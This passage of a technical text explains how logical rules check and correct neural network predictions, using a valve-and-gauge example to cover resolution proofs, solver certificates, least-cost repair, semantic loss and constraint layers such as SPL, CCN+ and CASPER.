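The empty clause has no literals, so nothing can make it true. Deriving it shows that clauses 1 to 4 cannot all be true, so the two rules entail V→G.

Published neuro-symbolic systems seldom name conditional proof or hypothetical syllogism. They mostly use resolution or use a solver to check entailment or satisfiability. *Casper* compiles its constraints in advance with a version of resolution for variables that have more than two values. Buleshnyi and colleagues give their constraints to the solver Z3. The textbook rules still make it easiest for a person to see why a derived constraint holds.

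### Why a solver can replace a hand proof

A solver can replace the hand proof because the proof rules are sound (they prove only what the premises entail) and complete (they prove everything the premises entail).

The proof system is sound because each of its rules is sound. Every rule except conditional proof derives only true lines from true lines, and conditional proof derives a conditional that is true whenever the remaining premises are. So no proof can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

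Completeness is more surprising, because it guarantees that a proof exists even if no one has found it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a method László Kalmár published in 1935 for building a proof from a truth table. For example, the formula (V→F)→((F→G)→(V→G)) is true in all eight rows of its truth table. For each row, the formula can be proved using that row's values as premises, such as V, F and G for the first row and V, F and ¬G for the second.

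These two proofs differ only in their last premise. By the deduction theorem, both "if G, then the formula" and "if ¬G, then the formula" follow from V and F. Since G is either true or false, the formula follows from V and F alone. Merging the proofs in pairs reduces the eight proofs to four, then to two, then to one that needs no premises.

Resolution is complete in a narrower sense. It can always derive the empty clause from an unsatisfiable set of clauses, which is enough for a solver. It can't derive every consequence directly. For example, it can't derive V ∨ G from the clause V alone.

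The reason is that resolution can eliminate atoms one at a time. It eliminates F by resolving every clause that contains F with every clause that contains ¬F, keeping the results and dropping the originals. Suppose some values of the other atoms satisfy all the remaining clauses, but neither value of F satisfies all the originals. Then the originals must include a clause A ∨ F with A false and a clause B ∨ ¬F with B false. But A ∨ B is one of the results, and it would be false too, which contradicts the supposition. So eliminating an atom never turns an unsatisfiable set into a satisfiable one. Once every atom has been eliminated, all that remains of an unsatisfiable set must be the empty clause.

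If a solver finds no assignment that makes ¬V ∨ F, ¬F ∨ G, V and ¬G all true, the premises entail V→G, and by completeness a hand proof exists. If it finds one, then by soundness no hand proof exists.

A person working by hand doesn't get the second answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural deduction, the step-by-step method of the six-line proof, offers no way to recognise that an argument is invalid. If F→G were missing from the premises, someone could keep looking for a proof of V→G without learning that none exists, while a solver would return a counterexample at once.

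All this concerns the method, but the program that implements it could still contain a mistake, so some solvers also write a proof file for a separate program to check.

### What the proof justifies

The proof shows that if V→F, F→G and V are all true, then G is true. It gives no evidence for the two rules or that the valve is open; evidence about the valve comes from the camera and the valve network. If the tank is empty, each step of the proof is still valid, but line 1 is false and the conclusion may be false too.

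Discharging the two premises gives (V→F)→((F→G)→(V→G)), the formula that is true in all eight rows of the truth table. It is true whatever V, F and G mean, so it contains no information about pipes. All the check's information about the plumbing comes from the premises and the readings.

The proof doesn't support the reverse rule, G→V, because the needle may move for some other reason. A closed valve doesn't entail a gauge at zero either, so the check doesn't flag a needle that stays up after the valve closes.

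The proof concerns only truth values, so it does not show that the valve network's 0.95 also applies to G. Hypothetical syllogism can fail when "if P, then Q" means only that Q is probable given P.

### Whether a proof adds anything to a truth table

For three atoms, the proof is arguably unnecessary. The eight-row truth table settles the question and takes less training to read. Soundness also means that a proof can never establish anything a complete table would not.

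The clearest advantage of a proof over a truth table is that it can be much shorter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument with six atoms whose truth table would need 64 rows and 1,408 entries, while the proof takes 18 lines. An example from the Open Logic Project can be proved in four lines, while its table would need 256 rows. A chain of 30 rules like V→F and F→G has 31 atoms, so its table would have more than two billion rows, but 29 applications of hypothetical syllogism connect the first atom to the last.

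An advantage of a proof over a table is that the engineers can keep part of it when a premise changes. If they correct F→G, line 4 of the six-line proof still holds and they need to revisit only the later lines. Reuse is a weaker reason to prefer a proof, since the program can store V→G and apply it to every later picture whichever method the engineers used to get it.

A proof also explains its conclusion. When the check flags an open valve with a gauge at zero, the proof shows an inspector that the valve should let water into the pipe and that the water should move the needle. If the premises included 200 other rules about the plant, the proof would still use only these two. A truth table doesn't show which premises are relevant. *Natural Deduction Proofs in SL*, a University of British Columbia teaching text, similarly notes that truth tables treat all valid arguments alike, even though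 some share a form, such as modus ponens, that others lack.

The 18-line proof shows how useful an explanation can be. It derives T→U from the premises P↔Q (P and Q have the same truth value), (S ∨ T)→Q and ¬P ∨ (¬T ∧ R), none of which contains the atom U. Near the end, the proof derives ¬T and then concludes T→U, a step that would work with any other atom in place of U. A truth table would show only that the argument is valid. An engineer reading the proof would notice that the premises rule out T, so T→U is true only because its "if" part is always false. If T were something a camera could observe, this would point to a fault in the premises.

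The remaining advantage of a proof is that someone else can check it without repeating the search for it. A small program can check that each line matches a rule. Checking a truth table independently means working out every row again.

The proof finder therefore doesn't have to be reliable. Sekiyama and Suenaga (2018), in *Automated proof synthesis for propositional logic with deep neural networks*, trained a neural network to build proofs step by step, with each proof written as a small program. A proof of V→F is a function f that turns any proof of V into a proof of F, and a proof of F→G is a function g that turns any proof of F into a proof of G. The proof of V→G applies f and then g, and is written λx. g(f(x)), where "λx" marks x as the input. The λ corresponds to conditional proof, because x stands for an assumed proof of V.

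The network chose the right next step 96.79% of the time. If errors were independent, a twenty-step proof would be right on the first attempt only about half the time, so the procedure keeps several partial proofs and extends the most likely one. Sekiyama and Suenaga did not claim to outperform the best symbolic methods. A wrong guess only wastes time, because a type checker, which tests whether the functions fit together, rejects any finished program that doesn't prove the formula.

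### When every resolution proof is long

Proofs are not always usefully shorter than tables. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, under which two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, there are 110 atoms, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. A person can see by counting that the 561 clauses contradict each other, but resolution has no rule for counting and has to work through combinations.

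Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs for formulas in this family grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. A better search strategy can't help, because no shorter proofs exist.

Accounts differ on whether to call this growth exponential. With n holes, a resolution proof needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero, which is exponential in n. But the number of clauses grows roughly with the cube of n, so relative to the length of the formula, the bound grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, therefore describe Haken's bound as superpolynomial and credit exponential bounds to later authors, who extended his technique.

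The difficulty also depends on the proof system. In extended resolution, a proof can introduce a new atom to abbreviate a longer formula, and Haken notes that the same pigeonhole formulas have polynomial-length proofs in this system.

The valve rules cannot cause this kind of growth, because resolving two clauses of two literals never gives a clause of more than two. With 100 atoms there are only 19,900 possible pairs of different literals, so a program soon runs out of new clauses to derive. The same is true of a class hierarchy made up of rules such as "if shark, then fish".

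Premises with exceptions can fall outside this easy class. The careful valve rules become ¬V ∨ ¬T ∨ F and ¬F ∨ B ∨ G, and resolving them on F gives a clause with four literals, ¬V ∨ ¬T ∨ B ∨ G. Deriving a check from two such rules is still easy, but it may be hard with hundreds of long clauses. Allocation rules, such as giving each of several pumps its own power socket, can contain a pigeonhole problem.

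Solvers can use methods other than resolution, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers believe that no method can solve propositional satisfiability in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Engineers who derive their rules in advance can let a solver run overnight on a hard case, but a check that calls the solver for every new input needs a time limit and a decision about what to do with a prediction when the time runs out.

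## Running the check and acting on a failure

The valve check needs no solver at run time, because the engineers derived V→G in advance and the program only has to compare two truth values. Engineers can rarely reduce hundreds of rules to one short formula, so in larger checks the program calls a solver for each new input:

1. Ground the atoms. At a cut-off of 0.5, the outputs 0.95 and 0.10 become the readings V and ¬G.
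2. Pick the claim to test, here ¬G, and load everything else as premises: V→F, F→G and V.
3. Test for entailment as before, by adding the negated claim, G. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", the premises entail the claim.
4. Otherwise, run the solver again with the claim itself. "Unsatisfiable" now means that the premises contradict the claim, and "satisfiable" means that they leave it undetermined.

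In the valve example, the run with G succeeds because all three atoms can be true. The run with ¬G fails, so the premises contradict the gauge reading. A check that rejects only contradictions can skip step 3.

### Narrowing down the conflict

If the plant had 200 other rules, the operator would not know where to look from a bare "unsatisfiable". Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. A core is minimal if removing any one of its formulas makes the rest satisfiable.

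A program can find a minimal core by removing formulas one at a time and rerunning the solver after each removal. If the remaining formulas are still unsatisfiable, the program leaves that formula out; otherwise it puts the formula back. In the valve check, one pass through the list removes the 200 other rules and leaves V→F, F→G, V and ¬G. There may be other cores, because the same input can break several groups of rules at once.

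### Proof certificates

A "satisfiable" answer comes with an assignment that anyone can test by substituting it into the formulas. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing similar to inspect, and found four solvers, including the widely used Z3, that wrongly reported "unsatisfiable" for problems that had a solution. This error causes a false alarm in a check that flags contradictions, and lets an unsupported claim through in a check that accepts only entailed claims.

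Solvers can therefore write a certificate, a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause. A separate program tests each clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP). It assumes the new clause is false and looks for clauses with only one literal that can still be true. Each such clause forces a value, which may force others, until some clause has no literal left that can be true. This contradiction shows that the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

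Philipp illustrates this with the clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. None of them forces a value on its own, so the certificate first adds the clause x. The added clause is valid because if x were false, the first clause would force y to be true, which would make the second clause false. Since x must be true, the third clause forces y to be true, which makes the fourth clause false and gives the empty clause.

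The valve conflict needs only one step. With V, F and G numbered 1 to 3 as before, and the clauses ¬V ∨ F, ¬F ∨ G, V and ¬G numbered 1 to 4, the certificate in the LRAT format is:

```
5 0 3 1 2 4 0
```

The new clause is number 5. It is the empty clause because no literals come before the first zero. The remaining numbers are hints that list the clauses to use in order: clause 3 forces V, clause 1 forces F, clause 2 forces G, and clause 4 is then false.

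The older DRAT format has no hints, so its checker has to search for the right clauses. Both formats can delete clauses the proof no longer needs. They also allow steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses, provided these steps never turn a satisfiable set into an unsatisfiable one. Preserving satisfiability in this way is enough for a refutation. Hints make checking fast. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT certificate from the solver CaDiCaL now takes less time than solving the problem.

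An LRAT checker can be small enough for its developers to prove it correct, which is impractical for a large solver that changes often. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, calls a component trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can at most make the check fail. A certificate moves the solver from the trusted group to the adversarial one. This works even for very large proofs. Szeider's tool checked 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem as the solver produced them, without storing any.

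The checker itself still needs scrutiny. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, a well-known DRAT checker. Philipp also deliberately swapped two exit calls in an early version of a new checker. The altered checker still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp's system now has two separately written checkers for most certificate formats.

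A certificate also covers only the formula the solver received. Szeider warns that a wrong encoding can lead to a true theorem about the wrong formula. If a program swapped the numbers for F and G when it wrote out the valve rules, a certificate could be valid without proving anything about the actual plumbing.

### Which item is wrong

The minimal core doesn't show which of its four members is wrong, because withdrawing any one of them removes the contradiction:

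| Withdrawn item | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| reading V | the valve is closed and the pipe is dry |
| reading ¬G | water is flowing and the gauge reads above zero |
| rule V→F | the valve is open but the tank is empty |
| rule F→G | water is flowing through the bypass |

Scores for individual rules don't settle the matter either. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train networks to estimate which supplied rules an image or video violates, but they stress that these scores are not causal explanations. In the valve example, nobody observes F, so the readings don't even determine which of the two rules would have failed.

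To choose between the four explanations, the program needs to know how reliable each item is. Least-cost repair gives an item with reliability p the cost ln(p/(1 − p)), its log-odds, and withdraws the cheapest set of items that removes every conflict. Suppose the engineers estimate that V→F holds in 98% of cases and F→G in 99%:

| Item | Stated reliability | Cost | Chance that it is the wrong one |
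|---|---|---|---|
| reading V | 0.95 | 2.94 | 27% |
| reading ¬G | 0.90 | 2.20 | 57% |
| rule V→F | 0.98 | 3.89 | 11% |
| rule F→G | 0.99 | 4.60 | 5% |

The lowest-cost repair changes the gauge reading from ¬G to G. The chances in the last column hold if the items fail independently and exactly one has failed. Each item's chance of being the failed one is then proportional to (1 − p)/p, so the item with the lowest cost is the most likely to have failed. But the gauge reading has a 57% chance of being the failed item, so the repair would change a correct item in 43% of such cases.

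More evidence can reverse the choice. Suppose a second gauge further along the pipe also appears to read zero, again with a reliability of 0.90, and a rule as dependable as F→G links it to the water. There are now two cores, and a repair has to withdraw something from each. Changing both gauge readings carries a total penalty of about 4.4, while changing V resolves both conflicts with a penalty of 2.94. The idea of explaining a set of conflicts by finding faults that include at least one from each conflict goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis.

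### When the cheapest repair is a mistake

Engineers should calculate the costs from measured error rates, not from raw network outputs, because a miscalibrated score can lead the program to change the wrong prediction. Suppose past records show that the valve was open in only 85% of the pictures that scored 0.95, while the gauge network's scores matched its actual error rate. The cost of changing V is then 1.73, which is below 2.20, so the program should change V and keep the gauge network's prediction. The choice reverses when the valve network's true reliability falls below 0.90.

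Adding costs also assumes that errors are independent. If one lamp causes reflections on both gauges, the two readings together provide little more evidence than one, and the program overestimates the cost of changing them. A rule's reliability can also change over time. V→F may hold in 98% of cases over a year but in none during the week when the tank is empty.

Log-odds measure how likely a mistake is, not how much harm it does. There is a 16% chance that one of the two rules has failed, which would mean water isn't reaching the pipe or isn't reaching the gauge. An operator would want to know about either. If the program changes the gauge reading to "above zero" without telling the operator, it removes the only sign of the problem. Layers that automatically repair a network's output carry the same risk.

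### Learning when a network is wrong

Designers can also use past mistakes to learn when a network tends to fail. Paulo Shakarian and his colleagues do this with error-detection rules, which state that a prediction of a certain class is an error if any of several conditions holds. A learning algorithm chooses the conditions from a list of candidates.

*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) applied such rules to networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. The candidate conditions included an implausibly high speed and the outputs of separate yes-or-no classifiers for each class. Across three networks, at least 98.7% of flagged predictions were errors, and the rules caught between 78% and 98% of all errors. Correction rules, which gave flagged tracks a new label, helped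 much less. The best result was a rise in overall accuracy from 0.747 to 0.760, and one network did not improve.

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) explains when discarding flagged predictions helps. Suppose the valve network reports "open" for 1,000 pictures and 950 of those reports are correct. V→G fails for 40 of the 1,000, and in 30 of those 40 the valve is closed. Discarding the 40 leaves 960 reports, of which 940 are correct, so the network's precision rises from 95% to 97.9%. It also removes ten correct reports, which lowers recall.

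In general, if P is the original precision, s the flagged share of the predictions and e the share of flagged predictions that are errors, precision changes by:

s/(1 − s) × (e − (1 − P))

For the valve this is 0.04/0.96 × (0.75 − 0.05), or about 0.029. Precision therefore rises whenever flagged predictions are wrong more often than the network's predictions overall. If the network's error rate is 5%, a check with 90% false alarms would still raise precision, but it would discard nine correct readings for every error it caught.

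Shakarian and colleagues argue that logical inconsistency should remain a sign of error when conditions change. This is plausible for rules that are true by definition, such as "every shark is a fish", but it fails for V→F when the tank runs dry, because the alarms are then false and e can fall to zero.

They also prove that moving flagged items into another class lowers that class's precision if the new label is right less often than the network's own predictions of that class. This makes correction harder than detection. The gauge repair has this problem because the new reading, G, has a 57% chance of being right, so adding such repairs to a set of mostly correct readings lowers the share that are correct.

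Conditions can be learned from data instead of written by experts. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) used pictures with a broad label, such as "tank", and a narrow one, such as "T-72". Its algorithm learned which pairs of labels signalled a mistake, and so recovered most of the label hierarchy. On three datasets, the algorithm's F1 for detecting errors was 0.83, 0.78 and 0.66, compared with 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64 for a neural network trained to do the same job.

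Results under unfamiliar conditions are weaker. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, combined six object detectors, each trained on aerial images from one kind of simulated weather. Their method, which is related to least-cost repair, selects which detectors' predictions to accept for each class, to label as many objects as possible while keeping contradictory labels below a limit. On 15 test sets with mixed weather, its F1 averaged 13.6% higher than the best single detector's.

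*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer detectors, found that the method had no advantage over a simple plurality vote on ordinary data. The learned error detector had a precision of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.19, so it missed about four errors in five. The method did better than the vote under attack, scoring 0.42 against 0.35 when an attacker made three of the six detectors agree on the same wrong label for 90% of objects. Both scores are probably too high, because the researchers first used the true labels to remove detections that matched no real object.

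### Choosing a response

A program that finds a conflict can respond in several ways:

| Response | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the prediction and raise an alarm | an interruption for every false alarm | a false rule blocks correct readings |
| Abstain and pass the case to a person | staff time, and fewer automatic answers | cases arrive faster than people can review them |
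| Ask again, with a new picture or another attempt | another run of the network | a lasting fault, such as a dirty lens, gives the same reading |
| Repair the cheapest item | very little | the repair changes a correct reading or hides a real fault |
| Fall back on a solver | solver time, and a full set of constraints | the answer obeys the rules but does not match the facts |

Rejecting or abstaining makes the remaining answers more reliable without producing any new correct ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compares six reliability layers for language models and reports that voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not fix them.

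Rerunning the network works best when it gets feedback on what was wrong with its first answer. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery-routing problem with time windows, on which standard networks produced impossible routes in 38.22% of cases. A method that refined its failed routes reduced this to 0.03% within ten steps. The valve cameras can't use such feedback, but a second picture may avoid a passing reflection. If the conflict remains, sending the case and its four-item core to an operator is safer than making a repair with a 43% chance of being wrong.

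### The proposer-verifier-solver argument

In Kong and colleagues' system, a program called the verifier tests each answer from the network (the proposer) against the constraints. If the answer breaks any of them, the verifier returns the specific faults, such as two equal digits in one row of a Sudoku grid, and the network tries again with this information as extra input. After a fixed number of failures, a complete solver produces a valid answer or proves that none exists.

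The system outputs an answer only if the verifier accepts it or the solver produces it, so if both work correctly, no answer violates the constraints, however poor the network is. Kong and colleagues distinguish this from a language model that can call a solver but doesn't have to, because such a model may not make the call or use the result. On Sudoku puzzles with fewer starting digits than in training, the best network they cite, AKOrN, solved 89.5% after 4,096 attempts at each puzzle, so the solver would handle the other 10.5%.

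Sudoku shows that the guarantee works, but it is a poor reason to use a network as the proposer. Kong and colleagues report that a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, far less than the network. Using the solver alone would be faster and always right. The network is worth including only if solving is slow, as in large routing problems, or if the input is a picture that a solver can't read.

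Kong and colleagues claim more broadly that certified correctness requires a symbolic component. This is partly true by definition, since they call a system certified only if every output passes a symbolic check. The testable part is that networks alone will keep breaking constraints when conditions change. They would consider their position refuted if a network with no checker and no built-in constraints broke the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on a benchmark chosen in advance. Such a network would still not be certified in their sense, but the case for adding a verifier would be much weaker for many uses.

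The argument is least convincing when the constraints are incomplete. If F→G is missing, for example, the verifier accepts the conflicting valve readings and the system's violation rate is still 0%, because the proof covers only the constraints someone wrote down.

The fallback solver has a related problem, because an answer that satisfies the rules can still be wrong. The starting digits and rules of a proper Sudoku allow exactly one grid, so a valid answer is also the right one. The two valve rules allow four combinations, one of which is a closed valve with a dry pipe and a gauge at zero. A solver that receives only the rules may return that combination whatever the cameras show. If it also receives both readings as fixed facts, it can only prove that no answer exists.

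Kong and colleagues reply that partial certification is strictly better than none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. Their reply is fair if the known rules are true and users remember which properties nobody has checked, since a molecule can satisfy every bonding rule and still be poisonous.

An example from Kong and colleagues shows how much an incomplete verifier can miss. They count unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, as a verifier for code. When GPT-4 revised its programs using tests it had written itself, the share of correct solutions on a standard benchmark rose from 80% to 91%. They list the 91% as a certified rate, but passing the tests did not guarantee correct output on other inputs, and 9% of the final programs were still wrong.

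## Building the constraints into the network's last layer

A verifier can reject a bad prediction, but the network will probably make the same mistake with the next similar picture. Designers who can change the network can also use the rules to train it, which doesn't guarantee that its predictions will follow them, or add a final layer that guarantees it never outputs a forbidden combination.

### A penalty for breaking the rules

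Training changes the weights in small steps. A plain pass or fail is no use as a penalty, because it doesn't show which small change would help. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, therefore measure how much probability a network gives to the combinations that obey the rules. Their method treats the outputs as independent, so the probability of each combination is a product:

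| V | G | Probability | Does V→G permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | yes |
| true | false | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | no |
| false | true | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | yes |
| false | false | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | yes |

The permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.145. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this total, −ln 0.145 = 1.93, and it falls to zero when the forbidden combinations have no probability.

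The loss depends only on what the rules mean. V→G and ¬G→¬V have the same truth table, so both give 1.93, and writing the rule down twice changes nothing. Penalties based on fuzzy logic can lack this property. For example, if "and" multiplies degrees of truth, listing a rule twice lowers its degree from 0.145 to 0.021. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the semantic loss is the only function that satisfies their axioms, one of which is that a stricter rule never has a lower loss.

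The designer adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses, to the ordinary loss for wrong labels. If the valve network outputs 0.95 and the gauge network outputs 0.10, a training step on the semantic loss alone raises the gauge network's final sum twice as much as it lowers the valve network's. The less confident output moves more, whether or not it is wrong.

Labels on the training pictures can correct this, but the penalty can also be used on pictures without labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with only 100 labelled examples and the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one of ten classes. The penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for every picture, it made almost no difference. A simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from making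 the network more confident in a single class, which would satisfy the rule equally well if the class were wrong.

After training, the weights are fixed and the network computes its outputs without using the rules. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, say this is why such networks can still make inconsistent predictions. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, argue that even a 0.001% probability of breaking a rule can be too high for a self-driving car. At 30 frames a second, that would be about one violation an hour.

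### Road scenes in 2022

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested how often networks break rules that nobody has built into them, using the street-scene videos and 243 requirements. Each box around a road user has labels for the road user's type, action and location. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which the requirements permit about 5 million. Most of the requirements (214) only forbid two labels from occurring together, such as a red and a green traffic light.

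The researchers trained six detectors, all state of the art at the time, without the requirements. Even at the most favourable cut-off, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one requirement, and at a cut-off of 0.9, 99% did. The rate probably rose because a high cut-off often leaves a box with no label for the road user, which the requirements also forbid. Accuracy did not reliably predict compliance, as RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but broke the requirements more often.

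Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty during training, a correction step on the output, or both. The best system used both and never broke a requirement. It scored 31.81 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 30.78 for the same detector without the requirements. Although at least 92% of that detector's predictions had broken a requirement, eliminating the violations raised accuracy by only about one point.

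### Removing the forbidden combinations

A Semantic Probabilistic Layer (SPL) replaces the last layer of a network and gives forbidden combinations a probability of exactly zero. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define its output as:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y is a combination of truth values. The network outputs q, the probability of the combination before the rules apply. The factor c is 1 if the rules permit the combination and 0 if they forbid it. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

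For the valve, c removes the 0.855 and leaves Z = 0.145. Dividing by 0.145 gives:

- V and G: 0.655
- not V, and G: 0.034
- not V, and not G: 0.310

The probability of V falls from 0.95 to 0.655, and the probability of G rises from 0.10 to 0.690. The most probable combination is now an open valve with a gauge reading above zero. Least-cost repair also changed the gauge reading. The two methods always agree if the outputs are independent and the repair is not allowed to withdraw a rule.

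With 41 labels, a program can't list trillions of combinations for every picture. SPL instead compiles the rules into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. A circuit for V→G splits the permitted cases into two branches, one for an open valve and one for a closed valve:

Z = V × G + (not V) × (G + not G)

Substituting the probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.90) = 0.145. The branches can't both be true, so the sum counts nothing twice. Each multiplication combines parts about different atoms, so the probabilities multiply correctly. The program builds the circuit once, then changes only the probabilities for each new picture.

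SPL also doesn't have to assume that the outputs are independent. In a working plant, open valves and moving needles usually occur together. A richer circuit for q can learn this from data, for instance by mixing one set of probabilities for a running pipe with another for a closed one. The semantic loss can't represent such links.

Prediction time is proportional to the size of the circuit, which may be enormous. Dickens and colleagues explain that answering questions in many probabilistic logics requires a weighted count of the permitted combinations. Computer scientists believe that no method can compute this count efficiently for every set of rules. An exact layer therefore has to restrict the rules it accepts or risk becoming too large to use.

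Kurscheidt and colleagues extend the idea to quantities, with rules such as "the flow out is no greater than the flow in". The sum in Z becomes an integral over the permitted region. Their program uses polynomials for q and cuts the region into simple pieces, which lets it work out most of this integral before training. In one test, the layer learned from drone recordings where people walk, and gave no probability to positions inside buildings. The number of pieces and polynomial terms limits how far the method scales.

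### Why the removed probability is a warning

After the division by Z, the outputs 0.655 and 0.690 look like ordinary, moderately confident predictions, and nobody can tell from them that the layer discarded 0.855 of the original probability. If the networks had given 0.95 for V and 0.97 for G, the layer would have discarded only 0.0285 and changed the outputs very little.

The discarded probability is the networks' estimate that the rule does not hold for this input. A value of 0.855 means that at least one network is badly wrong about its picture or that the rule has failed. The earlier calculation gave a 16% chance that the tank was empty or that water was bypassing the gauge, but the layer can't give these explanations any probability because it treats both rules as certain.

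A program can recover the warning by recording Z before the division. The semantic loss is −ln Z, so the training penalty can also trigger an alarm at run time. The alarm threshold has to suit the set of rules. If 200 unrelated rules each remove 0.01 of the probability, only 0.134 remains, though none of the conflicts is serious. Designers should compare each value with those from normal operation, or calculate the removed probability separately for each rule.

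### Settling one output at a time

CCN+ and CASPER set the outputs one at a time, in an order the designer chooses, and keep each output's most probable value if the rules allow it. This avoids adding up probabilities over whole combinations of outputs.

Without preparation, this procedure can get stuck. Suppose the order is V, G, F and the layer has only the original rules, V→F and F→G. It accepts an open valve and then a gauge at zero, because neither rule connects V directly with G. Now F has no legal value, since V→F requires water to flow and F→G forbids it.

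A compiler prevents this before the network goes into service. It works backwards through the order, eliminating one output at a time by resolution. To eliminate F, it resolves V→F with F→G and passes the result, V→G, to the earlier outputs. At run time, the layer keeps V true, must set G to true, and can then set F to true as well.

CCN+ works with true-or-false outputs, so an output with ten possible values needs ten atoms. CASPER, which is more recent, handles such outputs directly. Each part of a CASPER clause lists the values that an output may take. For example, suppose a gauge can read zero, low or high, and two clauses mention it:

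- The valve is closed, or the gauge reads low or high.
- The pump is on, or the gauge reads zero.

No gauge reading satisfies both lists, so the compiler adds the clause "the valve is closed, or the pump is on". It also has to look for conflicts among three or more lists. For example, three clauses might allow "zero or low", "low or high" and "zero or high". Any two of these lists share a value, but no value appears in all three.

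*Casper* proves that after compilation, every choice of earlier values that satisfies the earlier clauses leaves a legal value for the next output. The argument is the same as for eliminating an atom by ordinary resolution, with lists of values in place of true and false. If a choice left the next output with no legal value, the compiler would already have found the conflict and added a clause ruling out that choice.

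### How the layers change the numbers

CCN+ moves each output into the range that the earlier outputs allow. Under V→G, the output for G must be at least as high as the output for V. If the network gives 0.95 for V and 0.10 for G, the layer raises G to 0.95 when V comes first and lowers V to 0.10 when G comes first.

CASPER aims for a smaller change. When the network's preferred value is illegal, the layer selects the legal value with the highest probability and raises it just enough to win. It averages this probability with those of all the values that were ahead of it, and then puts the selected value ahead by a tiny margin, ε:

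new probability of the selected value = (its old probability + the sum of the m probabilities ahead of it + mε) / (1 + m)

Each of the m values that were ahead (or within ε) gets this new probability minus ε, and the other values stay the same. In an example from *Casper*, a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but the rules require yellow. With ε = 0.01, yellow rises to (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, the colour at 0.5 falls to 0.395, and the colour at 0.2 doesn't change.

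This formula approximates a projection, which finds the nearest set of probabilities that makes a legal value the largest. The approximation sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary. If the legal value has a probability of 0.1 and the others have 0.6 and 0.3, the exact projection gives about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, while the formula gives all three about a third. Both methods always select the same value, and the formula avoids a sorting step that would slow down a graphics processor.

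The correctness theorem holds for every input, every network and every order of outputs. If the set of clauses is finite and satisfiable and ε is small enough, the values with the highest probabilities after the projections satisfy every clause. The proof goes through the outputs in order. Compilation guarantees that each output has a legal value, and the projection gives a legal value the highest probability.

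Applied to the valve, the layers give these results:

| Layer | V | G | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.10 | open valve, gauge at zero (forbidden) |
| SPL with independent outputs | 0.655 | 0.690 | open valve, gauge above zero |
| CCN+, V first | 0.95 | 0.95 | open valve, gauge above zero |
| CCN+, G first | 0.10 | 0.10 | closed valve, gauge at zero |
| CASPER, V first | 0.95 | 0.505 | open valve, gauge above zero |
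| CASPER, G first | 0.495 | 0.10 | closed valve, gauge at zero |

The outputs of all five layers satisfy the rule, but they differ on whether the valve is open. In CCN+ and CASPER, the order the designer chooses determines the result, so it makes sense to put the more reliable network first.

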